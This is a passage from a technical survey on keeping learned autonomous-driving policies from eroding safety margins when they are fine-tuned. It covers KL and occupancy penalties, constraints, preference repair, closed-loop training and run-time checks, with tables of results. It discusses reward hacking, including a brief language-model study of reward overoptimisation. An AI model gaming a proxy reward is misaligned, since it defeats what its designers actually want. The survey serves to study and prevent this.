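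GRPO further weakens the penalty relative to the reward, because its normalised advantages for these two plans differ by 2 instead of 0.078. A β large enough to restrain the policy when it trains on raw scores may have little effect when it trains on normalised advantages.

### Penalising where the car ends up

The KL penalty above compares actions one situation at a time. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue from a new definition of reward hacking that the penalty should also compare the situations a policy reaches.

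The definition starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward is an *r-correlated proxy* if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the situations the base policy encounters and the actions it takes. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, margin erosion is reward hacking only if its harm outweighs the benefit of the extra progress by the designers' own standards.

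The correlation between the proxy and the true reward depends on whose driving supplies the data. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation when average speed was the proxy in the highway-merging task. Laidlaw and colleagues found a clear positive one when the base policy followed a common model of human driving, but training on the proxy still made the automated cars stop permanently on the ramp.

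Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. With each reward measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new policy's *occupancy measure* has moved from the base policy's. The occupancy measure is the distribution of situations a policy encounters and actions it takes as it drives, with later ones given less weight. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound falls below zero and no longer guarantees an improvement. The designer can't compute r exactly, because that would require knowing the true reward.

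A small change in each action can take a policy into very different situations. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated diabetes patient. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. They also prove that almost all penalties based only on actions cannot provide a general guarantee like the one above.

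The same thing can happen to a following gap. Suppose the reference policy's speed changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and fine-tuning raises their average by 0.2 m/s. The KL divergence is 0.08 at every replan, whether the gap is 30 m or has shrunk to 16 m. An occupancy penalty, by contrast, grows as the car spends more time at gaps that the reference policy rarely reaches.

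The choice of χ² over KL also matters for rare situations. If the new policy visits a situation 100 times as often as the base policy does, that situation's term in the average is 99 for χ² and 4.6 for KL, before weighting by how often the new policy visits it.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty on tasks from Pan and colleagues' study. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands for traffic and glucose. Values closer to zero are better.

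| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

In traffic, every penalty in the table prevented the failure and improved on the base policy, and the occupancy penalty was only slightly better than the others. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so a penalty on actions probably discourages that too. The occupancy penalty had a clear advantage in the glucose task, where the harm builds up through many small changes. Gradual loss of following distance looks more like the glucose task than the blocked ramp, but these experiments didn't measure it.

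The figures also somewhat overstate the penalties' benefit, because the researchers used the true reward to choose each penalty's strength. One variant, a KL penalty on situations alone, had a median of −1.34 in traffic with a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five runs performed very badly.

An occupancy penalty is harder to use than an action penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to distinguish the new policy's situations from the base policy's, and keep updating it as the policy changed. An occupancy penalty also improves on an action penalty only if the policy experiences the results of its own decisions during training. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the two penalties are equivalent when a language model writes a single answer to a prompt. By the same reasoning, they are equivalent in log-based fine-tuning, where the policy plans once from a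 recorded scene and never reaches the next one.

### A cap on danger

Constrained optimisation keeps danger out of the reward altogether. The designer defines a separate cost, such as 1 for each moment of close following, and solves

maximise J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d,

where each J is an expected total and d is the allowance. The standard method adds a Lagrange multiplier λ, a price on the cost that training adjusts by itself. The policy maximises

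J_reward − λ (J_cost − d),

and after each round the price changes to

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_cost − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the allowance and falls while the policy is below it. A policy that could earn more reward by taking more risk therefore tends to settle at the allowance, not below it.

In the earlier example, 20% of drivers follow at 1.2 s and the others at 2.0 s, and the shorter headway has an advantage of 1 point. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty of strength 0.5 raised the share of close following to 65%. Suppose we now add a limit that at most 10% of driving may have a headway below 1.5 s. With η at 2, and the policy fully retrained after each change, the Lagrange multiplier for this limit goes from 0 to 1.10, 1.24 and 1.31, and settles at 1.41, where the share of close following is exactly 10%.

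If the allowance for close following is 30%, the penalty weight settles at 0.73 and the share of close following at 30%. The policy then meets its safety limit but follows closely more often than the human drivers did. A developer who wants to preserve a safety margin therefore has to measure how often the starting policy follows closely and set the allowance no higher than that.

The definition of the cost can also let a policy reduce the safety margin. In this example, a headway of 1.5 s has zero cost, so a policy that can choose any headway could follow at 1.2 s for 10% of the time and at 1.5 s for the rest. It would meet the 10% limit with an average headway of 1.47 s, compared with 1.84 s in the log. The cost is also the same at 0.5 s as at 1.2 s. Laidlaw and colleagues argue more generally that constraints shift the difficulty from designing the reward to designing the constraints.

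### Choosing only among plans that look safe

Engineers at the delivery-robot company Nuro built an early driving system on this principle, called *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the constrained objective but doesn't use a multiplier. An imitation-trained model proposes several trajectories, and two critics rate each one. The first estimates future reward, such as progress along the route, and the second estimates future risk, such as collisions.

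At each decision, the system discards the trajectories whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. A task policy then chooses among the rest based on reward. If none remains, a recovery policy takes over and chooses to reduce risk until at least one acceptable trajectory is available again.

The threshold works like the allowance in the Lagrangian method. Suppose holding speed has a task value of 1.0 and a risk of 0.04, and easing off has a task value of 0.9 and a risk of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.05, both plans are acceptable, and holding speed is preferred because its task value is higher. With a threshold of 0.02, only easing off is acceptable.

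Booher and colleagues soften this all-or-nothing choice by dividing the task value by a number that grows with risk. One version of this divisor is exp(τ⌊risk / ρ⌋), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With τ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.02, the value of holding speed drops to 0.82, and the policy eases off even under the looser threshold. They introduced the division to avoid abrupt changes of behaviour near the threshold, but it also favours staying well below the limit.

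Collisions are rare, so the risk critic has little to learn from. Booher and colleagues address this by passing the outcome of a simulated drive back through many decisions at once instead of one at a time. They report state-of-the-art results in closed-loop simulation and a successful transfer to Nuro's real vehicles. Their simulator comparison measures collisions, road departures and distance from the human path, but not how much room the car leaves. The system's safety also depends on the risk critic, which can be wrong, and on the imitation model, since neither policy can choose a braking manoeuvre that the model doesn't propose.

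### Common manoeuvres in the wrong company

Two driving methods from 2026 restrict the policy based on what the recorded data contain, rather than on an estimate of risk. For example, pulling out at a junction is common in driving logs, but pulling out while a car on the main road keeps coming is not. An ordinary penalty on the ego vehicle's actions doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

*Beyond Policy Support* calls this *interaction distribution shift* and penalises it directly. Let e be the path that the human driver took, ê the path that the policy proposes, and o the recorded movements of the other road users. The loss of support in the data is

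ln[p(e, o) / p(ê, o)] = ln[p(e) / p(ê)] + ln[p(o | e) / p(o | ê)],

with every probability conditional on the scene. On the right, the left-hand term measures how unusual the proposed path is by itself. The other term measures how badly it fits what the other road users did.

Suppose that drivers at a junction pull out half the time and wait the other half. When they wait, the other car keeps coming in 90% of cases, and when they pull out, it keeps coming in 10%. In one recording, the driver waited and the other car kept coming. If the policy proposes pulling out, the path itself is as likely as the recorded one, so its term is ln(0.5 / 0.5), or 0. The interaction term is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2, so the policy is penalised for a manoeuvre that an action penalty would have allowed.

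Estimating these probabilities directly would be very hard, so the method trains two classifiers. One receives the ego path and the surrounding traffic, and learns to distinguish recorded pairs from pairs in which the policy's path has replaced the driver's. The other receives only the ego path. Subtracting the second classifier's output from the first's removes the effect of an unusual path and leaves the interaction term. The method doesn't have to predict how other drivers would have reacted.

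The developers trained on about 745,000 stretches of driving from nuPlan. The table compares imitation, offline RL without the interaction penalty, and the full method, all with the same network and data. The figures are nuPlan's closed-loop scores, which combine safety with progress and comfort.

| Test set and traffic | Imitation | Offline RL | With interaction penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard scenes, replayed | 78.4 | 78.8 | 78.3 |
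| Hard scenes, reactive | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Random scenes, replayed | 92.0 | 90.7 | 93.3 |
| Random scenes, reactive | 82.7 | 83.0 | 86.3 |

The penalty helped most in reactive traffic. Each score is an average over ten checkpoints, with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. The standard deviation measures variation during training, and separate training runs might vary more.

Results on InterPlan, a benchmark of difficult interactions, were more mixed. The method scored 51.1 in scenes with jaywalkers, against 43.6 for the best competing planner, but only 51.8 when it had to steer around an obstacle, against 73.0. A penalty on unusual behaviour might discourage the manoeuvres needed to get around an obstacle, though the tests don't isolate its effect there. The developers also used the policy to drive a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, among overtaking and leading vehicles,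 but they describe the results only qualitatively.

The interaction penalty is likely to do little to preserve following distance in steady traffic. A lead car usually moves in much the same way whether the car behind leaves 1.2 s or 2.0 s, so the penalty for closing up is near zero. It becomes large when the lead car brakes hard and the policy proposes to hold speed, because recorded drivers almost never do that.

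*DiDrive* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restricts only the ego vehicle's actions and handles other traffic through the policy's input. A diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise, first learns to imitate recorded driving. Training then gives more weight to recorded actions with good outcomes. On the road, the policy samples 32 candidate actions and uses several critics together to pick one. A separate encoder amplifies information about vehicles ahead as the risk grows, for example when the gap shrinks.

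The reward encourages progress by growing with speed up to a desired speed. It deducts 100 points for a collision or for leaving the road, and has no term for following too closely. Guo and colleagues trained on 1.1 million simulated steps in CARLA, with expert and random driving in a ratio of 8 to 2, and tested each method in 100 drives. The table shows results in the densest traffic, with 60 other vehicles. A drive succeeds if the car neither crashes nor leaves the road.

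| Method | Success, training town | Distance | Success, new town | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiDrive | 85% | 254 m | 81% | 283 m |
| Diffusion-QL | 77% | 222 m | 66% | 199 m |
| CQL | 74% | 245 m | 70% | 145 m |
| IQL | 33% | 237 m | 58% | 264 m |

A stationary car would count as a success, so distance driven matters as well as success rate. DiDrive drove further and succeeded more often than the other three methods. Removing the training stage that keeps the policy within the data cut DiDrive's success rate in the training town from 85% to 44%, although that stage also includes other changes that stabilise training, which may explain part of the drop.

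Unlike most of these studies, Guo and colleagues measured a safety margin. DiDrive had the best success rate in its comparison, but in dense traffic its time to collision (TTC) was below 2.5 s in 30.0% of time steps. Without the risk encoder, the figure was 33.0%, and collisions rose from 13% to 18% of drives, though with 100 drives that rise could be chance. They don't give the TTC figure for the recorded driving or the competing methods, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning narrowed or widened the margin.

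### Repairing a policy with pairs of examples

All the restrictions so far need a number for danger or for distance from the data. People often find it easier to say which of two drives is safer. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to make a trained policy safer without retraining it from scratch.

The method adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which developers commonly use to fit language models to human preferences. For a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻ in the same state, let

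Δ = ln[π(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)] − ln[π(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s)].

Training minimises −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This makes the preferred action more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it is under the reference policy.

Training on human preferences can reverse the drift, whereas a KL penalty only slows it. Suppose people judge the longer headway safer in 90% of comparisons. Ordinary DPO then converges to βΔ = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2. If β is 1 and the fine-tuned policy follows closely 65% of the time, DPO lowers that share to 17%, slightly below the 20% in the original log.

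Recorded drives rarely contain two actions taken in the same state. Verma and colleagues therefore take one action from a recording and sample the other from the current policy. They label the recorded action as preferred if the recording is safe and the sampled action as preferred if the recording is unsafe. These labels are noisy because the sampled action isn't always worse than a safe recorded action or better than an unsafe one. An imitation term on the safe recordings stabilises training, and without it the policy became overly cautious and its reward fell sharply.

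Each repair used 100 safe and 20 unsafe recordings. Verma and colleagues report that it reduced safety violations by more than 60%. The 12 tasks come from the Safety Gym and Bullet Gym simulators and involve walking, running and swimming robots, balls, a drone and simple car-like robots, but no road driving or traffic. The table shows the three car tasks and one of the tasks where reward fell most steeply. A cost below 1 meets the safety limit.

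| Task | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CarGoal | 0.44 → 0.38 | 3.69 → 0.30 |
| CarRun | 0.99 → 0.93 | 1.89 → 0.38 |
| CarCircle | 0.97 → 0.54 | 4.58 → 1.23 |
| BallRun | 0.95 → 0.41 | 3.88 → 0.41 |

The repair required little sacrifice on some tasks and a lot on others, and CarCircle remained above the limit. The researchers also created the preferences by sorting the recordings by a known cost instead of asking people, so the method hasn't been tested with raters who disagree or who overlook a gap that is slightly too short.

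### When the reference drives badly

A policy that stays close to a reference also keeps the reference's faults. In the car-following example, even an infinitely strong KL penalty leaves the car holding speed in 20% of scenes. *Beyond Policy Support* cites inherited faults as a reason to go beyond imitation. Noguchi and Yamamoto's imitation-trained policy collided in 73% of ordinary-traffic episodes, so staying close to it would have given very little protection.

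Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee has the same limit, since it compares the new policy only with the base policy. If the base policy tailgates, a new policy that tailgates just as often passes. A reference can still help prevent margin erosion, which is a fall from the starting level. But the developer should check the reference's headways and clearances before relying on it, and use filtered data or preferences to correct any that are too small.

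Another objection, from a language-model experiment, is that strict caution in offline training can make later reward hacking worse. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with DPO at three strengths of the penalty for leaving the reference. They then trained each version further on a learned reward and measured true performance by accuracy on school mathematics problems.

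Sahoo and colleagues measure damage by adding up the periods in which the learned reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of the true one. The total was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest. They suggest that a strict penalty leaves the model with a narrow range of answers, and that further training can then move it in few directions except towards the reward's blind spots.

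The evidence for this is weak. Three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The second round of training also had a penalty for leaving its starting point, which was stronger in the runs where the first penalty was stronger, so the three runs differed in two ways. Before the second round, the versions hardly differed in how varied their output was, and the strictest one became slightly more varied during it, which doesn't fit the explanation. The measure also ignores periods in which the true reward was ahead, and the run with the weakest penalty had very large swings in that direction.

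Other language-model work applies the caution to the reward instead of the policy. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the estimated reward of answers that are unlike the model's typical ones, so that an answer can't score highly merely because the reward model is inaccurate on unfamiliar text. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that too much pessimism also rules out good policies. For driving, *Beyond Policy Support* also lowers uncertain estimates. It trains five critics and subtracts the standard deviation of their estimates from the average, so a plan gets a lower value when they disagree about it.

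The concern about a narrow starting policy still partly applies to driving, because GRPO can only reinforce plans that the policy proposes. Safe plans that scored above average were also already rare in the hazardous scenes that Theodoridis and colleagues studied. Offline training that concentrates the policy on the most common manoeuvres could make such plans even rarer. A developer can check this before fine-tuning by sampling plans in hazardous scenes and counting how many brake.

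## Training in closed loop and checking plans on the road

Developers can train a policy in the situations that its own driving leads to, to teach it what to do once its small errors have used up the gap ahead. Holding the policy close to a reference doesn't teach it this. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and correct its plans just before the car follows them.

### Trial and error, or expert labels

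In the car-following example, the ego vehicle is still doing 20 m/s when it ends up 10 m behind a car doing 15 m/s. Braking at 1.25 m/s² is just enough to avoid a collision if the lead car keeps its speed. But if a policy learned from drivers who kept their distance, its training data may not include a gap like this.

In closed-loop reinforcement learning, the policy has to learn to brake by trial and error. It needs a great many attempts because a collision doesn't show which earlier decision was wrong or what would have worked better.

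Expert labelling gives it the answer directly. In the standard method, Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), the policy drives, an expert supplies the right plan for each situation the policy reaches, and the policy trains to copy those plans before driving again. Training minimises

E[ℓ(π(s), y\*(s))], averaged over the situations s that π itself reaches,

where y\*(s) is the expert's plan and ℓ measures how far the policy's plan is from it. Ordinary imitation can use the same loss, but it averages over the situations that human drivers reached. With DAgger, a single visit to the 10 m gap yields a complete braking plan to copy, so the policy learns to recover before its errors compound.

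This method needs an expert that can drive from any situation at any moment, which rules out asking a person each time. The policy also learns the expert's habits, including its following distance.

The 2024 Waymo work by Peng and colleagues is an early example of the trial-and-error approach, but their model needed no camera images. For a camera-based policy, rendering those images is the main use of compute.

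### A teacher that drives without cameras

In *OPTED*, Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) split the work between two simulators. They first trained an expert, the teacher, by reinforcement learning in PufferDrive, which represents a scene as a map with boxes for the road users. The teacher gets points for progress along the route while the car is in its lane, gets a small bonus for reaching a point ahead, and loses points for collisions and for leaving the road. The drive continues after a penalty, so the teacher also learns to recover.

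They then let a camera-based planner drive in AlpaSim. For each situation it reached, they copied the scene into PufferDrive, let the teacher drive on from there, and used the teacher's path as the planner's target. The loss gives most weight to the part of the plan that the car's controller uses.

The table shows results for two planners on 441 AlpaSim scenes, with the AlpaSim score multiplied by 100. "Imitation" means further training on human drives rendered in the simulator. "Steering back" means closed-loop training in which the target path returns to the human driver's path. An infraction is an at-fault collision or a road departure.

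| Planner and training | Score | At-fault collisions | Distance per infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTFv6, as released | 26.5 | 10.2% | 0.23 km |
| LTFv6, imitation | 12.8 | 26.0% | 0.24 km |
| LTFv6, steering back | 32.9 | 17.1% | 0.42 km |
| LTFv6, OPTED | 41.8 | 23.4% | 0.43 km |
| VaVAM, as released | 3.9 | 18.6% | 0.08 km |
| VaVAM, imitation | 25.2 | 12.8% | 0.18 km |
| VaVAM, steering back | 30.7 | 11.0% | 0.22 km |
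| VaVAM, OPTED | 37.1 | 13.5% | 0.25 km |

OPTED gave both planners their highest scores, but LTFv6's at-fault collision rate more than doubled. Da Col and colleagues point out that the rate doesn't account for distance, and that the fine-tuned planner drives further before anything goes wrong. They describe its distance between collisions as comparable to the released version's. On that account, LTFv6 improved mainly by staying on the road and became no better at avoiding other vehicles. The study doesn't report headway, TTC or clearance.

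The OPTED paper compares its method with direct reinforcement learning using a smaller policy that sees the map and boxes instead of camera images. OPTED reached 95% of the teacher's score after 6,800 practice drives, while reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. This difference matters because rendering is slow. In AlpaSim, 32 drives of 20 seconds took 524 seconds on eight high-end GPUs. At that rate, 6,800 drives would take about 31 hours and 6.2 million would take more than three years.

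OPTED moves the trial and error to a simulator where each drive takes few resources, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of practice, because the teacher trained on 22 million drives. After 22 million drives, the reinforcement learning policy also did slightly better, covering 3.47 km per infraction compared with 2.86 km for OPTED.

### Updating the speed but not the images

Zhu and colleagues found a faster way to train a policy on the results of its own driving. In their city-centre study, the planner's first planned segment was up to 0.7 m/s faster than the car's current speed, and a reward that scores single plans couldn't detect this. A full closed-loop simulation would reveal the problem, but generating new camera images took up most of the 17 seconds needed for each practice drive.

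They reasoned that the images hardly change if a drive lasts only a few seconds and the car stays near the recorded path. The speed reported to the planner does change. Their method, Human-Anchored Reinforcement Learning (HA-RL), therefore keeps the recorded images and updates only the car's own state:

plan k = π(recorded image k, simulated state k)
simulated state k + 1 = result of driving the first part of plan k.

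The reward then scores the whole path driven over several replans. A practice drive takes 0.9 seconds.

HA-RL also multiplies this reward by a factor that falls when the speed change in the first segment is far outside the range of human drivers. The table shows results from 90 test events, averaged over three training runs. All four versions started from the same imitation-trained planner.

| Reinforcement learning stage | Success | At-fault collisions | Stalls |
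|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a single plan | 78.1% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| Reward for the driven path, recorded images | 94.4% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| HA-RL, which adds the human speed range | 95.2% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Reward for the driven path, newly generated images | 93.0% | 1.5% | 3.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from scoring the driven path. The human speed range added 0.8 points, which is less than one event in 90. The range is also too loose to catch the original fault, because it allows an extra 1 m/s on either side. If human drivers sometimes hold a steady speed in a given situation, exceeding that speed by 0.7 m/s still receives the full score. After HA-RL, the planner's first segment was 0.07 m/s slower than its current speed.

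The method helped less on NAVSIM data, where success rose from 89.6% with the single-plan reward to 90.9% with HA-RL. It also depended on the imitation stage. When Zhu and colleagues applied HA-RL directly to the released planner, collisions fell to 0.7% but the car stalled in 14.1% of events. They didn't measure following distance in any version, so it is unclear whether the car kept wider gaps as well as colliding less.

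The imitation stage also had a feedback problem. The planner's inputs included the car's acceleration, which shows whether the human driver has already begun to brake. The planner learned to slow down because the car was already slowing down, regardless of what was on the road. When such a planner drives by itself, there is no human driver to start the braking. Zhu and colleagues set the acceleration input to zero in half of the training samples and added noise to the rest, so the planner had to rely more on the images.

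### Practice doesn't change what the reward pays for

Closed-loop training extends the reward to consequences that occur after a single plan ends, but it doesn't correct the reward's weights or add a missing term. If the reward gives no credit for a wider gap and the simulated lead cars almost never brake hard, more training only reinforces the policy's tendency to follow closely.

The automated cars that stopped on the ramp in Pan and colleagues' experiments had also trained in closed loop, but the reward for average speed still favoured stopping.

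Expert labelling has the same limit, since somebody has to choose the expert's reward. The reward for OPTED's teacher has no term for headway or TTC. Da Col and colleagues also found that a teacher with a better score can produce a worse policy. Two teachers with a different network design scored 97.4 and 97.7, compared with 93.3 for the one they chose. But the policies that copied those two covered only 1.75 and 2.08 km per infraction, compared with 2.86 km for the policy that copied the chosen teacher. They also accelerated and braked much less like human drivers.

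*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests what happens when the reward settings change. The researchers started with a policy trained by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the controlled cars in a simulation. During 100 billion simulated steps, each car received its own reward settings, ranging from cautious to aggressive, and the policy learned to drive according to the settings it was given. The researchers can therefore make the policy more aggressive without retraining it.

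They tested it on 1,000 difficult tasks in each of eight kinds of traffic. Switching from the normal to the aggressive setting raised its score from 58.5 to 69.9 and its at-fault collision rate from 3.75% to 4.38%, or about 50 more collisions in 8,000 drives.

Both can rise because of how the benchmark scores drives. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, and otherwise earns points for comfort and lane position. At the normal setting, the car ran out of time in 23.1% of drives and caused a collision in 3.8%. A car that is about to run out of time would score zero anyway, so it loses no points if it forces its way into traffic and crashes.

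CounterPlay itself tries to cure the hesitation without the added danger:

1. When a car fails its task, the method goes back to an earlier moment, chosen from the policy's own value estimates.
2. It replays the task from there with five reward settings, from cautious to aggressive.
3. It keeps a successful retry only if no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road that didn't do so before, or does so earlier.
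4. It repeats the retry with fresh randomness. If the car succeeds again, the policy learns to drive that way at its normal setting.

The table compares this with two alternatives that used the same amount of further training.

| Policy | Score, normal | At-fault collisions, normal | Score, aggressive | At-fault collisions, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.5 | 3.75% | 69.9 | 4.38% |
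| More self-play | 58.7 | 2.17% | 69.5 | 3.12% |
| Copying aggressive driving everywhere | 65.4 | 4.46% | 66.2 | 5.08% |
| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 2.57% | 73.6 | 1.92% |

A policy can therefore make more progress and crash less if it learns to drive boldly only where a test has shown that bold driving works. Removing the repeat in step 4 hardly changed the score but raised at-fault collisions at the normal setting from 2.57% to 3.1%.

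The test in step 3 checks only for crashes and road departures, so a retry can pass even if it forces another driver to brake hard. CounterPlay could therefore still teach the policy to cut in close. Wei and colleagues say they haven't yet measured how the trained policy affects the vehicles around it.

### Checking a plan before the car follows it

A run-time check works on the finished policy. It predicts where a plan would lead and, if the predicted margin is smaller than required, slows the car or substitutes another plan. Unlike constrained training, which limits danger on average, it judges each plan separately.

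Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, built such a system, CLRE, around VAD, the planner that Noguchi and Yamamoto also used. It handles each plan as follows:

1. VAD proposes a path for the next three seconds. An optimiser produces several variants of it, balancing closeness to VAD's path, progress, and distance from other road users.
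2. For each variant, CLRE predicts the outlines of the ego vehicle and of the others every quarter of a second.
3. It finds the smallest gap between the outlines and rejects the variant if that gap is below 5 cm.
4. The car follows the best remaining variant. If none remains, it follows the centre of its route and aims for the speed it had when the last acceptable plan ran out.
5. A forward radar limits the speed on whichever path the car follows.

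The radar limit is the highest speed v that satisfies

0.4v + v² / (2 × 4) ≤ d − 2,

where d is the distance to whatever is ahead. This allows for a delay of 0.4 s, braking at 4 m/s² and a final gap of 2 m. At a distance of 10 m, the limit is 6.6 m/s. That is far below the lead car's 15 m/s in the running example, because the formula treats every obstacle as stationary.

However, the limit applies only while the gap is closing, so once the ego vehicle matches the lead car's speed, it can keep following 10 m behind. The other test has a threshold of 5 cm, so CLRE guards against contact much more than against a thin margin.

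On the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, CLRE cut collisions from 117 to 97, although the car drove further. Collisions per kilometre fell from 8.19 to 5.62. Hu and colleagues then tested the system on 36 of the routes with parts of it removed.

| Version | Route completed | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 75.2% | 10 | 3.18 |
| Without the progress term | 57.6% | 2 | 0.79 |
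| Without the 5 cm test | 74.4% | 17 | 5.40 |
| Without the radar limit and new braking rule | 75.6% | 16 | 4.98 |

As in a training reward, the progress term here increases both progress and collisions. Removing it cut collisions from ten to two, but the car completed much less of its route, and its average speed fell from 2.43 to 1.64 m/s. Hu and colleagues caution that a stalled car may never reach where a conflict would occur, so even the collision rate per kilometre probably exaggerates the safety gain.

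The 5 cm test gives a cleaner comparison, because the distance driven was almost the same with and without it. Removing the test raised collisions from 10 to 17. These are small numbers from one set of runs, but they suggest that a separate pass-or-fail test catches conflicts that the optimiser had allowed in order to make more progress.

### One rule that does the braking

The clearest evidence for a simple check comes from Lao Siji, the AlpaSim competition entry based on openpilot. Gao and colleagues corrected its steering with expert labelling, in which a program with map access supplied a path back to the lane from situations the policy had reached by itself. They left braking out of the training, so no target path slowed the car, and the penalty for passing too close to an obstacle could only move the plan sideways.

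Speed control instead rests largely on a rule. Ten times a second, a separate layer keeps the planned path but sets the car's target speed to

min(v_set, v_curve, v_lead).

Here v_set is the higher of the car's speed when the policy took over and the speed the policy plans for two to four seconds ahead. The limit v_curve keeps sideways acceleration within bounds on bends. The limit v_lead comes from openpilot's own cruise control, which uses the policy's estimate of the position and speed of the vehicle ahead.

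The table divides the scenes that scored zero, out of 433, by cause. The last two rows are averages over three training runs.

| Version | Left the road or route | Front collisions | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before closed-loop training | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| Lao Siji | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |
| Lao Siji without the lead-vehicle limit | 19 | 76 | 8 | 103 |

Closed-loop training corrected steering, which it had targets for, but left front collisions unchanged. The lead-vehicle limit prevented most of the front collisions. The version without this limit also lacked two minor competition rules, but removing only those rules made no clear difference.

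The comparison somewhat overstates the rule's benefit. v_set is never lower than the speed at which the policy took over, so removing the lead-vehicle limit also removes nearly every means of braking for traffic. When Gao and colleagues used the speeds in the policy's own plans instead, the score was 0.790, compared with 0.763 without the limit and 0.908 with the full layer. The policy's own braking therefore helped a little, but much less than the rule did.

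### Correcting only what can be recovered

A check should intervene early enough to prevent a crash, but not so early that it takes over driving that was already safe. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) bases this timing on what the original policy can still handle.

The policy's *feasible set* contains every situation from which it would stay safe indefinitely. Its *recoverable set* contains the situations outside the feasible set from which some other driving could bring the car safely back. The method learns a correction δ and adds it only in the recoverable set:

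new plan = π(s) + g(s) × δ(s),

where the switch g is 1 during a correction and 0 otherwise. Training rewards the correction for returning to the feasible set as quickly as possible. After that, the original policy drives unchanged.

Guan and Li prove that this keeps the car safe as long as every disturbance leaves it in one of the two sets. They assume that both sets are known exactly and that the same action always has the same result. In practice, one neural network estimates whether the situation is feasible and another whether it is recoverable. A correction starts when the feasibility estimate drops below 0.3 and the recoverability estimate is at least 0.1, and it ends when feasibility rises above 0.9.

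They tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy had crashed or left the road in 244 of them. For comparison, they also retrained the whole policy with conventional reinforcement learning on the same hazardous training scenarios.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios kept safe | Unsafe scenarios in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Conventional reinforcement learning | 45.5% | 59.5% | 726 |
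| Recoverability editing | 48.0% | 99.1% | 140 |

The edited policy was unsafe in 140 scenarios, including 127 that it failed to repair and 13 that it made unsafe. The net reduction is therefore 43%, slightly less than the 48% that Guan and Li give in their summary. Conventional retraining repaired nearly as many scenarios but made 593 safe ones unsafe. It used only scenarios where the original policy had failed, so a more balanced training set might have made fewer safe scenarios unsafe.

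Returning quickly to the feasible set can mean speeding up. In one scenario, the car is braking for a red light when another vehicle pulls in from the side. Under the original policy, the car brakes harder and gets hit. With the corrections, it speeds up and passes the other vehicle with 53 cm to spare. "Safe" here means only that the car doesn't collide or leave the road, so the correction doesn't favor a wider gap.

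### Fewer crashes, smaller gaps

A check can reduce collisions while the average gap shrinks. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tested a check on four simple driving tasks: merging, highway traffic, an intersection and a racetrack. The check blocks any action whose estimated danger exceeds a threshold and replaces it with the one that has the lowest predicted danger. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. But in tests where the traffic changed moderately, the minimum distance to other vehicles or the road's edge fell by 17% to 36% in all four tasks.

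Tomashevskiy argues that the check lets the policy drive closer to others when that is acceptable and intervenes only when it isn't. The policy also spent less time at risky distances, which supports this argument. But a developer who looked only at collisions would miss that the gaps had shrunk.

The threshold may contribute, because a period of careful driving permits more danger later. It equals the danger still allowed for the rest of the drive, divided by the number of steps left, and tightens in dense or changing traffic. With an allowance of 10 points over 100 steps, the threshold starts at 0.1. If the car uses none of the allowance in the first 50 steps, the threshold doubles to 0.2.

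### What a check can miss or hide

A check can react only to what the car has detected. Lao Siji's lead-vehicle limit depends on an estimate of the vehicle ahead, and it was designed for following other vehicles. Many of the remaining front collisions were with crossing or oncoming vehicles, or with stationary ones during right turns. CLRE's radar provides some protection when the planner misses or misjudges an object, but only straight ahead.

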